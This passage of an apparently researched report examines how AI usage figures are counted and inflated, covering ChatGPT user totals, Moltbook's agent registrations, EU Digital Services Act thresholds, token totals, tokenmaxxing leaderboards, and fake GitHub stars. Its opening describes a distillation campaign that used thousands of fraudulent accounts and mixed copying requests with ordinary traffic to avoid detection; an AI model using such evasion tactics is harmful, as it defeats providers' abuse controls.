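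One reason to open false chatbot accounts is to copy the model through *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. This takes a very large number of questions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In one case, a network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests to make the copying harder to spot.

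These accounts hardly affect a user count, though they are a serious matter for Anthropic. If ChatGPT had a hundred times as many, they would still be 0.2% of its 1.2 billion users. They distort message counts more, because each account sent about 670 messages on average, but all 16 million exchanges equal less than 1% of the messages that ChatGPT users sent in a single day in 2025.

Marketing scripts could have a larger effect. Companies such as Profound and Peec AI track how often chatbots mention a brand by repeatedly asking them the same questions. Some trackers use the API that AI companies sell to developers, which shouldn't affect the count of ChatGPT users. But if a tracker uses the public website without signing in, and starts each question in a fresh browser with no cookies, every question could count as a new user.

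A hypothetical customer who tracks 200 questions a day in this way would create 1,400 apparent users a week. About 8,600 such customers would add 12 million users, or 1% of ChatGPT's count. That is possible for a growing industry, but only if OpenAI's bot checks missed all of this traffic. A tracker that asked every question from one account would add only one user.

*WildChat*, a public collection of chatbot conversations, shows signs of automated traffic. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their chats. They identified users by internet address and browser details, so nobody needed an account. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports very large spikes in both conversations and users after September 2024. Many of the new conversations followed a fixed template, as a program's would. When the study's researchers removed these conversations, the spikes shrank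 by more than half, but the number of users was still unusually high. They suspected that their simple filter had missed other scripts, so they excluded all data after that date from their main analysis.

The share of conversations from returning users fell sharply at the same time. People tend to return to a chatbot under the same identity, but a script that changes its IP address looks like a new user each time. OpenAI could publish the equivalent share for its logged-out visitors, and a sudden fall would be a warning sign of bot traffic. But WildChat was a small free service and an obvious target for bots, so the size of its spikes can't be used to estimate those on ChatGPT.

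### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook shows how inaccurate a user count can be when accounts are free. It is a discussion site, launched in January 2026, where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Within days, its home page showed about 1.5 million registered agents, and many reports presented this number as the size of a new society of machines.

To join, a person told their agent to read a page of instructions on the site. The agent registered itself through a programming interface and returned every few hours to read, comment and post without further prompting. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, said his own agent had registered 500,000 accounts.

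Wiz then found that the code Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to its database, and that the database lacked the rules that should have restricted what the key could access. Anyone who found the key could read and change nearly everything in the database. Wiz found private messages, about 1.5 million login tokens for agents and 35,000 email addresses there. It told Moltbook, which fixed the flaw within hours.

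The database also linked agents to their human owners. Wiz found only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. The agents were probably distributed very unevenly. If the total still included Nagli's 500,000 accounts, one person had created a third of it, and everyone else averaged about 59. The number of people may also be lower than 17,000, since one person could have signed up as more than one owner.

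Some of the "agents" on Moltbook may not have been AI. According to Wiz, a person could post under an agent's name by sending the site a simple command, and the site had no way to check whether an AI had written a post.

Moltbook's count of 1.5 million registered agents was about 88 times the number of people who had joined. It was also a poor measure of work, because a registered agent may never have done anything. Outsiders learned of the gap between agents and people only because Moltbook failed to protect its data, and the figure might otherwise have gone unchallenged.

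Moltbook's factor of 88 can't be applied to ChatGPT, because Moltbook published registrations, while OpenAI counts accounts that sent a message that week. Moltbook also invited automation, so a person who wanted a hundred agents there was using the site much as its maker intended. False accounts take some effort to create on a service that requires a login and checks an email address or phone number, and each one costs money every month if the service requires payment. Anthropic's case shows that determined companies will still open thousands of false accounts, but the 24,000 in that case are far fewer than Moltbook's 1.5 million registrations. The logged-out part of ChatGPT's count is the most similar to Moltbook, since it requires neither a login nor payment, and OpenAI doesn't publish its size.

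### Whether 1.2 billion is roughly right

App data give the best outside support for OpenAI's figure. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, put ChatGPT at one billion monthly app users in June 2026. Dividing by 1.3, DataReportal's ratio of monthly to weekly users, gives about 770 million a week. OpenAI's weekly count was close to a billion at the end of July, so app users would account for roughly three quarters of it. People who use only the website could plausibly make up much of the rest.

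That calculation is rough. The ratio was ten months old and came from a different firm's data, and people with the app on their phones may return more often than others. Sensor Tower's figure is also an estimate, and someone who uses both a phone and a tablet may be counted twice. But the estimate doesn't rely on OpenAI's own reporting, and scripts that visit a website don't affect it.

Subscriptions are harder to fake but cover much less of the total. In December 2026 OpenAI reported 100 million paying subscribers among its 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026). In February it had reported 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Paying subscribers therefore make up about a twelfth of the current count, and payment data can't show whether the other 1.1 billion are separate people.

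Browsing records also suggest wide use. In the panel of American households that Shi and colleagues studied, 20.9% visited ChatGPT's website at least once in ten months. The figure excludes app use, and a household can contain several users, so it is useful mainly as a check on the order of magnitude.

In October 2025 DataReportal also found that OpenAI's figures indicated significantly higher use than the independent sources it had compiled. Those sources may have missed some people, but duplicates and cookies would also make OpenAI's figures higher than theirs.

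OpenAI also benefits from reporting a large user count. *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, which promotes its advertising business, mentions more than a billion weekly users. Advertisers can't reach all of them, because ads appear only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, and in October they appeared in only 89 countries. However, fake accounts use up OpenAI's computing power.

ChatGPT's count of 1.2 billion users is probably right to within a few tenths of the total, and duplicate accounts are a larger worry than bots. If ChatGPT had the same shares of duplicate and false accounts as Facebook reported for 2021, the count would represent about a billion people. The true figure could be lower if logged-out visitors make up a large part of the total. Surveys can be used to check the number of people separately.

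OpenAI has begun to give the count less weight. In a memo to staff on December 3, its president, Greg Brockman, called weekly users a "proxy" that is a step away from revenue, and made the present value of expected revenue the company's main measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, connects the change with a stock market listing planned for 2027. Brockman doesn't suggest that the user count is wrong, and OpenAI still plans to increase it. But a public company is accountable for the figures it gives investors, and so far OpenAI has announced its user count mostly on stage or in blog posts.

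## User counts in law and company filings

In the European Union, how strictly the law regulates an online service can depend on how many users it has. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. The European Commission can designate a service with 45 million or more, about a tenth of the EU's population, as a *very large online platform* or *very large online search engine*. Designation brings extra duties, so a company has a reason to keep this count low, even though it may want a high one to show investors and advertisers.

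### What the Act counts

The Act's unit is the *average monthly active recipient*, which can be a person or an organisation. The European Commission's 2023 guidance, *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients*, treats a recipient who sees content on a platform as active, so a shopper who scrolls past a listing counts without buying anything. The test for search engines is narrower, because the user must submit a query and see indexed information in response. The published figure is a six-month average, so someone who searches in only one of those months should add one sixth to the figure.

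Under Recital 77, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, people count as users whether or not they have an account. Where possible, a company should count someone who uses both a phone and a laptop as one user, and it should leave out incidental use through links on other services. But the Act gives companies no right to track people to avoid double counting, so a visitor who never logs in can easily be counted twice.

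Under the guidance, companies that can identify bots or scrapers "may discount" them but don't have to. Two services with the same human audience and bot traffic can therefore publish different numbers while both follow the guidance. The guidance is also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act allows the Commission to adopt a binding counting method, but the Commission had not done so when Garot reviewed the case law in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* in 2026.

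Google's figures show how much double counting is possible. Goodwin reports in *ChatGPT search has 41 million average monthly users in EU* that Google Search had 355.7 million signed-in recipients and 424.4 million signed-out ones. Goodwin added the two and concluded that Google was nearly 20 times as big as ChatGPT search. The sum is 780 million, but the EU has about 450 million people, so many of them must have been counted more than once. The European Commission's list of designated services gives 364 million for Google Search. It gives 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits for LinkedIn, which are different units.

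Some companies don't publish an exact number. In 2023 Amazon disclosed only that its store had more than 45 million recipients, according to the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025). Many smaller services state only that they are below that threshold.

### ChatGPT's European count

OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT search, and it has grown more than sixteenfold in about two years.

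| Period or date of the figure | Average monthly recipients in the EU | Multiple of the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before October 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 41.3 million | 3.7 |
| Disclosed in October 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.9 |
| On the Commission's list at designation, August 2026 | 159.1 million | 1.3 |
| April to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 1.2 |

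Goodwin gives the first two figures, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) gives the third. The latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, where the company says it calculated the figure "solely for the purposes of complying with our DSA obligations" and warns against relying on it for anything else. The stock-photo site Pexels attaches a very similar warning to its own count, so this is probably a common legal precaution.

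ChatGPT's European user count covers people who used its search features, so it leaves out anyone whose questions ChatGPT answered all month without searching the web. Suppose every exchange had a 6% chance of triggering a search, roughly the share that Amani and colleagues found. A person with 50 exchanges a month would have a 95% chance of being counted, and a person with five would have a 27% chance. If ChatGPT began searching twice as often, the lighter user's chance would rise to 47%, and the European count would grow even with no new users.

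OpenAI also widened access to ChatGPT search, opening it to everyone with a free account in December 2024 and to logged-out visitors in February 2025, which probably explains much of the first jump. The series is therefore a poor guide to how fast ChatGPT itself spread in Europe, but it is more useful as a measure of the scale of use. If every recipient were a different person, 185.6 million would be about 41% of the EU's population.

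### The designation of August 2026

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It also designated the discussion site Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms. All three had "declared" that they reached the threshold, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. According to a note to the Commission's list, providers report the numbers, and the Commission may still assess how they calculated them. The list marks only Pornhub and Stripchat as cases where the Commission determined the position itself.

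ChatGPT's user count had been high enough for at least ten months when the Commission designated it a very large online search engine. Slaughter and May, a law firm, points to a debate over whether a chatbot could be a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" and qualifies because it can search the web. The designation covers all of ChatGPT, although the published user count covers only its search features.

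OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess the risks ChatGPT poses, including to elections, public security and children's well-being, and take steps to reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### How many bots it would take

The optional bot rule matters more the closer a service is to the threshold of 45 million recipients. If a service reports *N* million recipients, a share of 1 − 45/*N* would have to be non-human for the true count to fall to the threshold.

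| Service | Reported recipients | Excess over 45 million | Share that would have to be non-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, latest figure | 185.6 million | 140.6 million | 76% |
| ChatGPT, at designation | 159.1 million | 114.1 million | 72% |
| Reddit | 57.2 million | 12.2 million | 21% |
| WhatsApp (its Channels feature) | 51.7 million | 6.7 million | 13% |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | 1.6 million | 3.4% |

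No plausible bot filter would bring ChatGPT's user count below the legal threshold. Even if half of the 159.1 million had been scripts and duplicates, nearly 80 million would have remained. The legal question therefore doesn't depend on how OpenAI treats automated accounts, which outsiders can't see.

Removing false accounts could take Roblox below the threshold. Its count would fall from 46.6 million to 44.3 million if 5% of the accounts in it were false, the share Facebook reported for 2021, and Roblox chose to remove them. Roblox may already have excluded bots from the 46.6 million. Reddit would stay above the threshold, at about 48 million, even after removing both that 5% and the 11% that Facebook estimated for duplicates.

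A single low figure wouldn't end Roblox's designation, because under the Act that happens only after a service has stayed below the threshold for a full year. The Commission did end Stripchat's designation in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later (PPC Land, 2026).

### Zalando's 83 million or 30 million

The fullest court ruling on how to count users concerns Zalando, a German online fashion shop. Zalando sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods on the same site. Only the other sellers' part of the site falls under the Act's platform rules, because a shop that displays its own goods isn't hosting anyone else's information. The Commission counted more than 83 million recipients. Zalando argued for about 30 million, which it derived from the value of the other sellers' sales.

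The EU General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, ruled against Zalando on September 3, 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' information. Zalando shared a single product page with other sellers of the same item, and customers learned who was selling it only after choosing details such as a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as having seen the other sellers' information. Sales were also the wrong basis for the count, because a person who looks without buying is still a recipient.

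The court took the same approach to bots. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* interprets this to mean that a company must in effect overcount if it can't remove bots without processing more personal data. The company is also not allowed to exclude visitors who have been inactive for, say, 30 minutes on the assumption that they are bots. Garot explains that overcounting does no harm when the law only depends on whether a number exceeds a threshold, while undercounting would defeat the Act's purpose. That reasoning holds for a service with 159 million recipients but is less convincing for one with 46.6 million, where a 4% overcount would decide the outcome.

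Companies may exclude accidental visits, and many do so by setting a minimum visit length. The court noted minimums from 3 to 45 seconds, and Zalando used 10. A minimum also filters bots. The median visit lengths in *Proof-of-Agentness* suggest that a ten-second minimum would remove more than half of simple bots' visits but keep more than half of AI agents' visits. A 45-second minimum would also remove most visits by people, although a person needs only one long enough visit in a month to be counted.

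Zalando complained to Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method leads to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law", and it has appealed. The complaint has some force because, as A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) points out, different providers' counts are not necessarily comparable. But the court left each company responsible for choosing a reliable method that doesn't undercount.

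### Dividing up a bill

The Commission also uses the counts to divide its supervision costs among the designated services. For the 2023 fee, it used estimates from Sensor Tower and Similarweb rather than relying on the companies' own numbers. The companies' methods, data sources and precision differed, and some claimed confidentiality, according to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025).

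The court accepted the use of outside estimates, because a fair fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. But it annulled TikTok's fee decision because the Commission had set out its counting method in an annex to the decision instead of in a *delegated act*, a type of EU legislation that Parliament and the member states' governments can block. TikTok's fee stands for now, and the Commission has up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final to fix the problem. Garot reports that the Commission has appealed. Five companies, including Google and Meta, have also challenged their fees, partly over user metrics, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

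The Commission thus relied on the companies' figures to decide whom to regulate and on independent estimates to decide how much each should pay. This is legally awkward, since the court also held that "active recipient" must mean the same thing in both settings, but it is a sensible way to handle uncertain data. If a service is far above the threshold, an error of tens of millions of users doesn't change whether it is regulated, but an error of 10% in its count shifts part of the bill onto its competitors.

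### What American securities law asks

US securities law has no comparable user threshold, but it makes companies answerable for the user counts they give investors. In January 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on performance measures that companies publish alongside their accounts, including monthly active users. Under this guidance, a company should define the measure, explain how it calculates it, and tell investors why it is useful and how managers use it. The company should also disclose the estimates and assumptions behind the figure if leaving them out would mislead. If it changes its method, it should explain the change and its effects, and consider restating earlier figures.

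The SEC did not define a user or tell companies to remove bots, but these rules would fill several of the gaps in ChatGPT's worldwide weekly count. If OpenAI were listed and had started counting logged-out visitors partway through the series, it would be expected to disclose the change, provided the effect was large enough to matter to investors.

In June 2022, SEC staff asked Twitter to disclose the method and judgements behind its estimate of spam accounts. They did not do their own count. Twitter replied that its existing disclosure was adequate.

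Listing documents can give a flattering user count alongside a more useful one. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its prospectus reports more than 212 million cumulative individual users by the end of September 2025, but an average of 27.6 million monthly active users over the first nine months of 2025, and about 1.8 million paying users. The cumulative total is nearly eight times the monthly count and can only grow, because it still includes people who tried an app once in 2023. Someone who reads only a headline about 212 million users would miss this difference, which an investor can see in the full document.

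### Whether liability can replace an audit

The law against securities fraud also covers private companies that raise money from investors. IRL, an American social app for organising events, raised $170 million in 2021 and claimed 20 million users. The company shut down after an investigation by its board concluded in June 2023 that 95% of those users were automated or from bots, which would leave about a million people.

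In its lawsuit against Abraham Shafi, founder of the app IRL, the SEC alleged in July 2024 that he had told investors the app was attracting users on its own, while hiding millions of dollars spent on advertisements that rewarded people for installing it. People often cite IRL as a case about bots, but this lawsuit is about what advertisers would call undisclosed purchased traffic. Users gained this way can be real people and still be poor evidence of demand for the product.

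In 2021, Charlie Javice sold Frank, a website that helped students apply for financial aid, to the bank JPMorgan Chase for $175 million. She claimed that Frank had more than four million customers, but it had about 300,000, and she had invented the rest. Before the sale, an outside data firm confirmed the number of entries in the customer list but not whether they were real people. The bank found out only when it sent marketing emails to 400,000 of the supposed customers and most failed to arrive. A jury convicted Javice of fraud in March 2025, and a judge later sentenced her to just over seven years in prison.

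Penalties like that should discourage companies from inventing user counts outright. In both cases, though, the money had already changed hands when a board or a buyer with access to internal records checked the number. Advertising's auditors regularly examine measurement companies' methods before anyone alleges a loss, though they miss things too.

When a company lists its shares in the United States, investors can sue over a material false statement in the registration document without proving intent to deceive or recklessness, which most other fraud suits require. A user count in that document therefore deserves more trust than the same count announced on stage.

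Yet liability gives companies more reason to word their user counts carefully than to count users carefully. A company that reports "accounts, some of which may be duplicate or automated" is telling the truth whether the automated share is 1% or 20%, unless it knows enough about the share to make such vague wording misleading. Financial auditors don't normally give an opinion on user counts. Small errors can also last for years, as Twitter's double counting of linked accounts did.

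The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act come closer to the outside checks that advertisers have. They cover a designated service's general duties under the Act, including the duty to publish its user count, so ChatGPT's European figure may be checked by outsiders before its worldwide one is. But the auditors will apply rules that make removing bots from the count optional.

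## Counts of tokens, downloads and workplace use

European law and American securities rules give companies some guidance on counting users, but no comparable rules exist for tokens. Token totals have also grown much faster than user counts. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) reported that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month in May 2026, about seven times as many as a year earlier. Monthly users of its Gemini app rose from 400 million to over 900 million over the same period. Their daily requests grew more than sevenfold, so the average user was sending roughly three times as many as before.

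Pichai called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption. They are a reasonable proxy for how much text, sound and video the models process, but one person's message can use hundreds of times as many tokens as another's.

### One message, 1,000 tokens or 254,000

Companies generally count both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which can multiply the number of tokens used to produce a short reply.

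Agents add far more to token counts, because a model retains nothing from one step to the next. The software running it has to resend the whole record at each step, including the instructions, the pages opened and the actions taken. 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, a report on China's token use, describes agents searching, rereading their context, calling tools and going through several rounds of feedback in a single task.

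In an invented example, a person asks a chatbot which of two phones has the better camera, then asks an agent to find the cheapest offer. The agent starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 200 that the model writes and 800 from a web page, so the model reads 3,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 22,000 at the twentieth.

| Invented numbers | Chat question | Same question with reasoning | Agent task, 20 steps | Agent task, 40 steps |
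|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens read | 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 900,000 |
| Tokens written | 500 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,000 | 254,000 | 908,000 |

The 20-step task uses 254 times as many tokens as the chat question. Only about 22,000 of those tokens are distinct text, and the rest come from rereading it. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the total by 3.6, because each later step involves reading a longer record. The scale is realistic, since the shopping agent that Peeters and colleagues tested read about 148,000 tokens over 25 steps.

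If the agent fails at the end of a 20-step task and starts again, the task takes 508,000 tokens and the person still gets one answer. So a token count can rise because agents are failing more often, or drop because a better agent finds the offer in fewer steps. A supplier can also store the processed text and charge less for rereading it, but Pichai's total doesn't separate reread tokens from those read for the first time.

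Some tokens are used without anyone sending a message. In May, Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that runs around the clock on Google's servers, and programmers have begun to build *loops*, which start an agent on a schedule or after an event such as a failed test. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 software projects and found such loops in 217 of them, or 0.6%. It also cites a report of one loop, set up to deal with failed tests, that used about eight million tokens in 48 hours, as many as 8,000 of the chat questions in the example. Loops could therefore make up a noticeable part of a token total even though they are rare.

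### What the published totals include

Google publishes at least two token counts. One is a monthly total of tokens processed "across our surfaces", meaning the company's products and services in general. The other covers its *API*, the connection that lets developers and companies use its models in their own software. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) calls this "direct API use". *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the API figure rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later. The Gemini app's monthly users grew by 54% over the same period.

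In May 2026 Google's API figure was 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 27 trillion a day, roughly a quarter of the company's total. Google didn't break down the rest, but much of it presumably came from features such as the AI Overviews in its search results.

Token counts can grow faster than the number of users, as they did among Google's own developers. Their AI tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than three trillion by May. Google's workforce didn't grow sixfold in those two months, though more of its engineers may have started using the tools. Pichai doesn't specify whether the company-wide total includes this internal use, which the Media Rating Council would want reported separately.

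China's official total is larger, at over 500 trillion tokens processed a day by the country's models as of June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), which notes that this measures processing, not users. Officials had reported 140 trillion a day for March. A rise to more than three and a half times that figure in three months would be extraordinary, and one company's figures make it look doubtful.

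TechNode (2026) reported that Doubao, a model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, processed over 120 trillion tokens a day in March. TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026) gives the figure for June. If the national totals include all of Doubao's tokens, the rest of China's daily use grew from 20 trillion to 320 trillion tokens in one quarter, while use of Doubao, the biggest model, grew by half. It seems more likely that the national count for June covers services that the March count missed.

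The two sets of figures also disagree about daily token use at the end of 2025. China's statistics bureau put the March figure 40% above the end of 2025, according to a headline from 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026), which implies about 100 trillion a day at the end of the year. A report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, put June at nearly four times December, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), which implies at least 125 trillion. In November, 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026) still used the 140 trillion figure to show thousandfold growth since early 2024. Updating that comparison with the 500 trillion figure may mix two different counts.

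Token counts include images and video as well as text. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* attributes Doubao's volume mainly to AI-generated video. A country's count can therefore jump because people are generating more video, even if they ask no more questions.

The research firm IDC counted 1,944 trillion tokens in China for the whole of 2025, according to Cheng's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*. That averages about 5 trillion a day, a small fraction of the official level at the end of that year. Rapid growth during 2025 explains part of the gap, but most of it is probably because IDC counted only tokens from models that businesses rent as a service.

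OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account, publishes weekly usage by model. Up to July 26, 2026, Chinese models had processed more tokens on OpenRouter than American ones for 13 weeks in a row and held the top five places, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). But OpenRouter processed only about a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when Google's API alone processed about 14 trillion. OpenRouter's figures leave out chatbot apps and anything developers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

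Developers who use a router can easily switch to a cheaper model, and the Chinese institute put the average price of typical foreign models at nearly nine times that of Chinese ones. The OpenRouter ranking is good evidence of what these developers choose, but it can't show that China uses more AI than the United States.

| Count | Latest figure found | Tokens per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
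| Google, total | Over 3.2 quadrillion a month, May 2026 | About 105 trillion | Google's products and services |
| Google, API | Nearly 32 billion a minute, third quarter of 2026 | About 46 trillion | Other companies' and developers' software |
| China, official | Over 500 trillion a day, June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | Model processing nationwide; exact scope unclear |
| Doubao | 180 trillion a day, June 2026 | 180 trillion | One company's models |
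| IDC, China | 1,944 trillion in 2025 | About 5 trillion on average | Models that businesses rent |
| OpenRouter | About 1 trillion a day, late 2025 | About 1 trillion | Developers who go through the router |

### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

People who pay for tokens normally have a reason not to waste them. Employees have little such reason when their company pays the bill and ranks staff by how many tokens they use. In 2026 workers at several large technology companies began *tokenmaxxing*, or using as many tokens as possible to look good on such a ranking.

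The best-documented case is at Meta, where an employee used company data to build an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. The news site The Information, quoted by Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reported that the leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend". It recorded 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, including 281 billion from one user.

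The average was about 700 million tokens per employee, but one user reached 281 billion in 30 days, about 400 times as many. The user's software would have had to process 108,000 tokens every second, day and night. No one could read or write that fast, so agents must have accounted for nearly all of the tokens.

Gergely estimated that the 60.2 trillion tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and thought Meta might have paid over $100 million after discounts. The list-price estimate works out to about $15 per million tokens. The shopping agent in Peeters and colleagues' tests cost about $2.70 per million at OpenAI's prices, and at that rate Meta's month would have cost roughly $160 million. A bill in the low hundreds of millions seems more plausible than $900 million, because most of the tokens agents use are input, which costs less than output.

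The public record on Amazon is thinner. The company set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which drew on the Financial Times. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) relies on three unnamed people even for how widely Amazon had rolled out MeshClaw, its in-house tool for building agents.

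The 80% target and the leaderboards can be gamed in different ways. A developer needs only one pointless question a week to count as an active user, and further questions don't count toward the target. A token ranking counts all usage, so a competitive employee can always gain by leaving another agent running.

The evidence that people actually did this comes from employees who spoke anonymously:

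- **Amazon:** some staff said that colleagues were running unnecessary agent tasks to raise their totals. One said that managers were looking at the numbers.
- **Meta:** engineers described agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and said that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. One suspected that Meta wanted the records to train its next coding model.
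- **Microsoft:** an engineer who feared being seen as using too little AI admitted asking it questions that the documentation already answered, and having it build features that would go straight in the bin.
- **Salesforce:** an engineer said that a desktop widget showed each person's spending beside a minimum the company expected, and that colleagues paid to build things unrelated to their jobs.

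These accounts are consistent with each other, and the Microsoft engineer's is more credible because it admits something embarrassing. But they come from a handful of people, who may have spoken to reporters because they were unhappy with the policy.

Meta took the leaderboard down after The Information's report. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has nevertheless defended heavy use. He said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result, and advised, "Keep doing it. No limit." Amazon told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they didn't believe managers were ignoring it.

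Nobody has measured what share of the tokens was wasted, at Meta or anywhere else, so Meta's waste could have been 5% or 60%. Meta could probably find out by drawing a random sample of sessions, weighted by tokens, and checking whether anybody used the results. Gergely's sources say that colleagues there can look up one another's prompts.

Meta's 60 trillion tokens equal about 2% of what Google processed in a month, so worldwide totals would hardly change even if all of those tokens had been useless. Inflation is a much bigger problem for a manager who uses the same dashboard to find out which teams have adopted AI, because the people being measured have the most reason to inflate the number.

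### Downloads and stars

Programmers share much of their code as *packages*, which other programs download and build on, and investors often treat download counts as a sign of how widely developers use an AI tool. These counts included automated downloads long before AI agents added to them. npm, the main library for JavaScript packages, said in 2014 that it counted every successful request for a package file, including those from automated build servers and from robots that copy the whole library.

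A build server assembles and tests a program each time somebody changes it, often on a freshly wiped machine that has to download every package again. If five developers share a project that runs 60 such tests a day, each package it uses gets 1,800 downloads in a 30-day month. If the team then adds a coding agent that keeps trying changes until the tests pass, and the number of runs triples, the same five people account for 5,400 downloads. A big company that keeps its own copy of the package lowers the count, since it may download the file once for a thousand programmers.

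Model downloads have similar problems. Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, counts requests for one designated file in each model's folder, so that a model split into several parts isn't counted several times. But it also counts requests that only check whether the file has changed, so a program that already has the model can add to its downloads. Xinhua reports that a senior official at China's industry ministry put worldwide downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, which is more than the world's population. That total shows that the models are easy to get and that a lot of software fetches them, but it gives almost no idea of how many people or companies run them.

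*Stars* on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, work like bookmarks or likes, and they can be bought. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2026), He, Yang and colleagues searched the site's public records from 2019 to 2024 for two signs of fake stars: accounts that starred a project and did almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that starred the same projects within a short time. Fake stars surged in 2024. About one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars in July 2024 had signs of a fake star campaign.

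The study's title calls the fake stars "suspected" because there was no list of confirmed fakes to check against. But GitHub had removed around 90% of the flagged projects by early 2025, a far higher share than it removes in general, which is good indirect evidence that the flags were accurate. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malicious software. AI projects were prominent among the rest. Bought stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a handicap, so the effect on a well-established AI tool is probably modest. A sudden burst of stars on a new project is more suspicious.

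### More code, fewer extra releases

Companies also measure AI adoption by how much code agents write. A common unit is the *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that somebody should review before it goes into the main program. Lulla and colleagues cite a Stripe engineer who said that the payments company's agents produce about 1,300 pull requests a week, and a report that Mozilla used a loop to produce 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in a month. They know of no published study or dataset behind either number.

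Outsiders can count some AI-written code because several coding agents add their name to the changes they make. These counts tend to be too low, since developers can switch the label off and code copied from a chatbot doesn't carry one. Measures of the share of code that AI wrote can also overstate how much of it is kept if they include lines that a person deletes the next day.

None of these figures can show whether the extra code led to more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared the two and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads of the software did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

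A team that made 100 changes and published 10 releases a quarter would make 280 changes with the largest increase in activity, 180%, and publish 13 releases with a 30% increase. The number of changes per release would rise from 10 to about 22. Someone who measured output by code changes would think the team was producing 2.8 times as much software, when it was publishing 1.3 times as many releases. The 180% is the top of a range, so the gap will often be smaller.

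Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because each one could contain more improvements than before. But if that were the whole explanation, more people would probably have wanted the software, and the download figures show no sign of that, even though build servers inflate them. A more likely explanation is that writing code was only one of the slow parts of making software. People still have to decide what to build and review the changes, and commenters quoted by Lulla and colleagues complain that agents working overnight open more pull requests than a team can review.

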